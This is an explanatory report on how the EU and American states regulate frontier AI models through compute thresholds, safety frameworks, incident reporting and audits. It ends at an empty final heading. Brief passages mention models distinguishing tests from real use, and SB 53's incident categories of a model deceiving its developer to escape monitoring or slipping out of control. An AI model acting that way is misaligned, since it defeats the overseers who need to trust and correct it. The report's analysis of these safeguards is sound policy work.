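# Regulating general-purpose and frontier AI models: how rules on developers, releases and uses affect innovation and harm

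## The choice regulators face, and the terms needed to follow it

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing code and describing photographs, and that other companies can build into their own products. Most rules for such models date from 2023 or later, after the chatbot ChatGPT had introduced one to the general public. The rules differ mainly in the stage at which they apply. A government can put duties on the company that trains a model, set conditions for the model's release, restrict particular uses of it, or leave people who are harmed to sue afterwards. Each option guards against some harms but misses others, and each places the burden on different people.

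The European Union (EU) defines a general-purpose AI model as one of "significant generality" that competently performs many distinct tasks and can go into a variety of other products, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. American writers often call this a foundation model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the group changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 as frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both.

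### From training to everyday use

An imaginary company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are small pieces of the training data, such as words and parts of words. The numbers of parameters and tokens largely determine the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Engineers count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), and several legislatures have set a compute threshold, an amount above which a law applies.

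The company is the model's developer, or "provider" in EU law. It collects and filters the data, then runs the main training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Some developers own the chips and others rent them. A second round of training rewards the answers the company wants and penalises the rest. Up to this point, the developer controls almost everything that matters: the data, the behaviour it rewards, the tests it runs and the decision to stop.

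A developer's own engineers may use a model for months, for instance to write code, before any customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know especially little about models at this stage. Rules that apply only from release do not cover this internal use.

The developer can release the model in two ways. It can keep the parameters on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, so it can still watch for misuse, update the model and cut a customer off. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

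A firm of 40 people now builds a hiring tool on the model. The firm is a downstream business, and it sells a system, meaning a model plus everything around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that includes the model GPT-5. The firm writes the standing instructions, chooses which parts of a job application the model receives and designs the screen that shows the ranking, but it cannot see the training data. An employer that buys the tool to screen applicants is a deployer, an organisation that uses AI in its own work, and its recruiters decide how far to trust the ranking. The applicant has no control over any of this and may not know that the tool exists.

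### Where a rule can apply

| Point | What brings the rule into play | Who bears the first cost | What tends to slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Revenue or AI spending above a threshold | Large developers | A small company with a dangerous model |
| The model | Training compute or measured ability | The developer of that model | Harm that comes from the product around the model |
| The release | Sale or publication | The developer, shortly before launch | Internal use, and later changes by others |
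| The use | A purpose such as hiring or lending | Downstream businesses and deployers | Misuse by people who ignore rules |
| The harm | An injury that someone can prove | Whoever a court holds responsible | Harm too large to repay or too hard to trace |

Rules at the same point can be mild or strict. A legislature may ask a developer only to publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks. It may require pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines the model before the public can use it. Licensing is the strictest option and makes it illegal to release a model without official permission. Rules on uses usually cover only high-risk uses, meaning those that affect people's jobs, credit, health, safety or rights.

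Most of the debate has been over whether to regulate models or their uses. People who favour rules on use want developers free to experiment, while people who favour rules on models want to limit the paperwork to a few developers so that everyone else can adopt the technology freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise both positions. Use rules, they argue, raise costs for the businesses that buy AI, which deters customers and so burdens developers anyway. Model rules depend on a measurable proxy for danger, usually training compute, which becomes less reliable as training methods change. They would rather regulate the five to ten American companies at the frontier, identified by a test such as yearly research spending, and examine how each company behaves as a whole, including its defences against insiders. This approach suits the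 novel and severe risks they have in mind, but it does little for a job applicant whom a hiring tool has wrongly marked down, and they accept that harmful uses may need separate laws.

### Two errors, and why generality invites both

A regulator can burden useful work for little gain in safety, or leave a real harm without a remedy. Bengio and colleagues call the timing version of this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to harm.

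Patience alone would not solve the problem, because no single party knows enough to make a good rule work. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and its tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use. The user cannot inspect the model, and even someone with access to all 400 billion parameters would learn little from reading them. A law that makes the developer answer for everything therefore pushes it to test for uses nobody will attempt or to refuse whole classes of harmless requests, while a law that leaves everything to the 40-person firm makes it answer for flaws it cannot find.

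The outcome depends on the harm. Suppose a criminal uses the invented model to help break into a hospital's network, splitting the job into small requests that each look innocent. The hospital has no contract with the developer and may never identify the criminal. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer is best placed to notice. But a model that refused every question about software flaws would also refuse to help the people who repair them. Bengio and colleagues regard it as an open question whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

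With the hiring tool, the firm and the employer are better placed than the developer to notice a problem. Suppose the tool ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same record. The firm can discover this by comparing similar applications, and the employer by looking at who gets interviews. The developer, which did not set out to build a hiring tool, may not know that this one exists. It can help by telling the firm how it built and tested the model.

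In the third case, another downstream business instructs the model to act as a devoted friend. A teenager talks to this companion chatbot for hours a night, withdraws from other people and comes to harm. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show more loneliness and less social contact, according to Bengio and colleagues. This pattern does not establish how much of the loneliness the apps cause. A ban would take the apps away from many people they do not hurt, but without any rule the teenager's family could only sue.

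The last harm falls on someone who never used the product. A user uploads a colleague's photograph to an image app that runs on the model and gets back a sexual picture, made without the colleague's consent. Hardly anyone defends this use, so the difficulty is preventing it. A filter in the app can block such requests, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home can remove the filter.

Bommasani and colleagues count biased outputs and sexual images made without consent among the harms with clear evidence. In mid-2025 they described the evidence on AI-assisted hacking as growing but unsettled. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The best-documented harms mostly affect one person at a time and arise far from the developer, while laws on frontier models are meant to prevent rarer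 events with far more victims. Evidence about one kind of harm does little to show whether the other needs rules. For both kinds, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

### From licences to disclosure

The early American proposals were strict. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some level of capability, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He also wanted an agency with the power to withdraw a licence, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed much the same for models such as GPT-4 in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023,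 archived by AGORA), which Congress did not enact. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and further duties where a model poses systemic risk, the EU's broad term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. By May 2025 opinion in Washington had shifted, and Fortune (2025) described Altman's new Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his first.

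California came closest to enacting a strict American AI law. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the California Legislature passed in late August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, along with large modifications of such models. Developers would have had to judge for themselves whether their models were safe enough, without needing a licence, but they would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care, and the state's Attorney General could have sued them.

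Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, an early form of safety framework, with an edited version for the public. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for those other internal purposes. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026 and would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought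 enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that put the public in imminent danger, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, not counting damages.

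Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, an exclusion that put the idea of marginal risk into statutory language. Of the four harms above, only the hospital attack could have qualified, and most attacks on a single hospital would fall well short of the threshold.

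Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) in effect accused it of both errors. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

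His first objection is better supported. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same month that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell outside the bill. The second objection fits the bill's text less well. A shop that used a covered model to write its advertisements would have had no duties under SB 1047, because these fell on developers, their auditors and the operators of computing clusters, though the bill might still have affected the shop through higher prices or later releases. A stronger objection is that developers would have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified, which is a heavy demand on anyone who publishes a model's parameters.

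The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had argued for acting before harm occurred, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*) backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The bill never took effect, so neither side's prediction was tested.

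Newsom instead commissioned the study by Bommasani and colleagues, which favoured disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law built around published safety frameworks. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. These laws target catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills and found that the strictest had failed while those close to existing industry practice had passed; the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out the shutdown requirement.

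The Trump administration opposes even the lighter state laws and has asked Congress to override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. But after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026, the White House considered government review of the most capable models before release, according to CSIS, and in June it settled on a voluntary scheme.

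## Which models and companies a law covers

A law on frontier models needs a test to identify them, and legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen training compute. The EU relies on it heavily, while the American states combine it with the developer's revenue. Some critics would rather use a company's spending.

### How to count training compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

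training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 reflects the work that training involves. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue trained 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so its total is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

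The model's training used about 3.6 times as much computation as the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, which is 10^25 operations. The threshold in American state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26, and the model would need almost three times as much training computation to reach it.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations used in training from the hardware, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes a chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate. About 20,000 such chips would train the imaginary model in six weeks. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, which would not move this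 model across either threshold.

### The European tests

Under the EU's lower threshold, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute. The threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it has a wide range of abilities. The Commission first proposed a different number, but changed it after finding that universities and non-profit groups had trained several of its examples below 10^23 purely for research.

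The AI Act reserves its systemic-risk duties for models whose abilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", and it presumes that a model above the upper compute threshold, 10^25, meets that test. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run begins.

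The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with test scores that show its model lagging behind the leaders. The imaginary company might have a plausible argument, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 13 times as much as the company's model. But the company would have to supply the evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered it. Pointing to good safeguards would not help, because the Commission still classes a risky model as risky when it has safeguards.

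The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

A business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the 40-person hiring firm trained the model further on a billion tokens of job applications, it would use 2.4 × 10^21, one five-thousandth of that. If a business cannot find out the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, it may use a third of 10^25 instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A business that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, as the European Commission's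 *General FAQ* explains. The rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later work all counts as part of the same model.

These Commission interpretations of the Act do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the EU could read the Act differently.

### The American tests

CSIS reports that the US threshold of 10^26 training operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and that most state bills have followed it. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has some basic duties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must do more, including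 publish a safety framework. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the extra duties by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

The imaginary company has four times the revenue needed to meet SB 53's revenue test, but it has no duties under the law because its model used too little computing. A developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total, so the company could reach the threshold by spending another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on improving the same model. A small business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems not to be covered, since the definition refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use".

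New York eventually adopted the same test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). According to the legal news service JD Supra, the first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from one of these for more than $5 million, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one so that it picks up similar abilities. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both cost tests, adopts California's two thresholds and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

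The distillation test was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the test because they realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which it would have missed. But that is a reason to widen the test, and deleting it reduced the law's reach over small models. It seems at least as likely that legislators wanted to match California.

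Removing the $100 million cost condition makes the law cover more models. As computing gets cheaper, a cost condition excludes more and more models trained with over 10^26 operations. Without one, only the revenue test spares small companies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two numbers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like New York's law, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage in mid-2026, would use spending alone. It would apply to a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS sees this as another attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly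 cost only $6 million to train but followed a long and much more expensive series of experiments.

Few other governments have set a threshold. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they found do not define general-purpose AI. They also note that the leading French and Canadian developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below California's threshold on estimated compute. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and a model of that size is in the EU's strictest class but is not covered by the American laws.

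### What compute lines miss

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers and tends to do better the longer it works. Part of its ability therefore comes from computation at the time of use, which a threshold based on training computation does not include. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that nearly every other frontier company soon adopted the method.

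Small models gained most visibly. The o1-mini model would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Epoch AI judges that it and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below even the EU's 10^25 threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 at coding and mathematics. Developers can also have dozens or hundreds of small models work on parts of one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than a single large model just because each member took less training.

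How to count training compute is also open to dispute. When governments first wrote compute thresholds, about 99 percent of the computing went into the main training run. By mid-2025 industry observers thought that later stages took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to rise. These stages use a lot of synthetic data (examples generated by a model). Someone must decide whether to count the computing used to generate those examples, along with failed runs, abandoned experiments and any learning a model does after release.

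The Commission says a developer that privately generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out safety tests, experiments that only informed its engineers, and the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. Leaving out the larger model's training simplifies the calculation, but a small model can then gain much of the larger model's ability with almost none of that model's compute counted.

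California's definition covers the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's method, but the developer could argue that it is still below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with identical thresholds may cover different models because they count operations differently. They also warn that companies will have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and that regulators will then spend their time checking calculations without making anyone safer.

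Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 was then close to the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The AI Act lets the Commission make the change itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the updates need new legislation to take effect.

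### Why legislators use them anyway

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are rough. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and abilities, but chose it because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can calculate fairly easily. They can also calculate it in advance, so a company planning a training run knows whether the law will apply before it buys any computing, and can budget for lawyers and safety staff. Under a test based on measured ability, the company might find out only after it had paid for the training run.

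The compute thresholds also exclude nearly all developers. A university group or a start-up with a few hundred chips can work out with one multiplication, without hiring a lawyer, that it falls outside the upper EU class. California's legislators wanted this, and the findings in SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They told the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether a company can know its status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two points but badly on the third, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

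How precise a threshold needs to be depends on what the law requires of models above it. If developers only have to publish a plan and report incidents, covering a harmless model by mistake takes up some staff time. If they need a licence, the same mistake could delay a useful product by months. The critics' best evidence concerns the opposite mistake, where a capable model falls below the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold does not solve that problem, because small models can now do what only large ones could do a year or two before. Solving it requires a second test, such as the EU's power to designate models that fall below the threshold.

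### How many models are above each line

The latest available count for the lowest threshold, 10^23, is from July 2025. According to the technology news site The Stack, Epoch AI had by then identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

Epoch AI published a detailed list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025. It contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out 22 more. Only one model, Inflection-2, has a compute figure that came directly from its developer. The other 32 figures are estimates. Epoch marks nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by as much as 5 in bad cases. An outsider who misjudged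 the imaginary model's compute by a factor of 5 could put it below the EU's threshold or above California's.

In the newest count, from May 2026, CSIS cites Epoch's data and reports three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are also estimates, and they don't match the earlier list, which put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and had more models in total. The data don't justify CSIS's conclusion that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. None of the three models is from Anthropic or Google, which make some of the world's strongest models but disclose so little about training that Epoch has had to infer their compute from test scores and remarks about cost. Developers know how much compute they used, and their duties depend on that total rather than on outside estimates.

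Epoch AI projects that, if past trends continue, about 30 notable models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's upper threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since one developer may release several large models a year. But if the number of models grows at anything like these rates, both thresholds will soon cover many models that are behind the frontier.

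### Covering the company instead

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering developers based on their spending. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only work on broadly capable models. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on computing costs alone.

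They argue that such a test would need fewer updates, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their products do. It would spare start-ups and direct the few officials who understand the technology to where they are most useful. It would also remove the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, whatever it called the model.

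Ball and Ramakrishnan argue partly that some dangers do not belong to any one model. A spy may steal a training method, or an employee may sabotage a safety system. A company may also own one model that can act independently but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge, and using them together may create the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as companies because a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can instead approve medicines product by product, because a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

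SB 53 is already partly of this kind, since the safety framework must also cover security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described combining a model-based test with company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step. However, revenue is a weaker guide than spending, because a laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. Under SB 53, it would have only the basic duties in the meantime.

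A company might try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

### Why not test for danger directly?

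Instead of using proxies, a legislature could cover any model with a specified dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer would then come under the law by discovering that its model was dangerous, so its safest legal strategy would be to test and publish less. That could be a serious loss, because the public relies heavily on developers' own tests for what it knows about these risks.

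Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which abilities are alarming and how to measure them. The abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. One purpose of regulating frontier developers is to settle such questions, so a law that applies only after they are settled comes too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a capability test for clear and extreme cases, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

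The objection has less force against the EU's version. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission whether or not it has tested the model, and must produce evidence about the model's abilities to leave the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using evidence from other people, so its developer still gains something by not testing but cannot be sure of staying out.

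### A cheap and capable newcomer

Suppose the larger company spends $600 million a year on AI research, including $150 million on computing for its models. Suppose also that a start-up with no revenue spends $80 million a year and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the larger company's total. Clever training and long reasoning at the time of use make the start-up's model as good as any in the world at finding flaws in software.

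| Test | Status | The company with $2 billion in revenue | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP | Applies | Covered | Covered |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Applies | Covered | Outside, unless the Commission designates the model |
| 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Applies in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Outside | Outside |
| Distilled from a covered model for over $5 million | Dropped in New York | Outside | Covered only if it learned from such a model |
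| Over $5 million on one model and $100 million on all models in a year | Michigan bill | Covered | Outside |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Outside | Outside |

The newcomer spends far too little to meet the spending test, and the larger company doesn't meet it either. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the imaginary model, and Anthropic's chief executive put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. A real company can therefore train a model well above the EU's upper threshold for a small fraction of $1 billion. Lowering the amount enough to cover the newcomer would also cover many ordinary software companies and give up the proposal's main attraction.

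Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They argue that the leading companies would still pose risks and need oversight. For the other developers, they suggest separate rules if they remain few, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They are wary of strict limits on who may own or use powerful models, because such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

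Of the laws in the table, only the EU's provides a way to cover the newcomer without new legislation. Because the model is above 10^23, the Commission can normally ask for its technical documentation, which could help it decide whether to designate the model. A newcomer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from keeping this documentation, but anyone, including the Commission's scientists, can download and test the model. In both cases somebody has to notice the model first, and by then it may be in wide use.

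California considered and then dropped a slower procedure, in which the Attorney General would have reported to the legislature on dangerous developers behind the frontier. But legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

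## Published safety plans, incident reports and audits in American law

SB 53 requires a company above California's thresholds to write a safety plan, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. No official has to approve a model before the company trains or releases it. If the imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue uses enough extra computing on its model to pass 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer, subject to all of the law's duties.

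### What California requires

The main document is the safety framework, which the statute (archived by AGORA) requires the company to write, publish on its website and follow. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then adds, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It also covers outside assessors, security against theft of unreleased weights, incident response, and how managers make sure that staff follow the plan. It addresses risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people supervising it.

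The statute lists the topics that developers must cover but lets them decide how to address each one. A developer could comply by restricting access to a model once it helps novices through half the steps of a laboratory test, or by waiting until it helps with nearly all of them. A California Assembly committee analysis confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that never hires outside assessors could apparently comply by disclosing that fact.

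The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework, even to weaken it, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Most leading developers already publish a "system card" with a new model, which meets the requirement if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe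 the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It does so every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

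- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 1, 2027.

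Employees are another source of information. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

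SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while training a model probably does not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is a strong word, since the engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But the people most likely to notice problems during training may not work in safety, and so may lack the special protections.

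Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk (honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt). For the imaginary company, $1 million is 0.05 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no penalty under this clause if it doesn't.

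### Where New York and Illinois differ

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, a developer covered in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline for any incident that fits both states' definitions.

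Illinois made the larger addition with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will be annual from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues summed up their advice to California as "trust but verify". They start from the premise that developers know far more about their models than any government office does. A legislature can therefore let companies choose their methods, require them to disclose what they chose and what they found, and use that evidence to write better rules later. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because this approach lets legislators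 act before they know which precautions work.

If three developers publish how they test whether their models can help with biological weapons, outside scientists can compare the tests and notice that one company skips a step the other two consider essential. If an incident later occurs at that company, legislators have grounds for making the step compulsory. The comparison depends on disclosures that are honest and reasonably alike. SB 53 penalises false statements but does less to make disclosures alike. In its findings, the legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties in the law prescribe no common tests or scale.

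Sixteen companies had already made similar promises voluntarily at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. California's legislators found that the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They named no company and gave no count, so their finding is little help in judging how far any one signatory fell short. Companies that ignored their Seoul promises risked embarrassment, but under SB 53 the Attorney General can sue a large developer that ignores its framework.

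### What the first year showed

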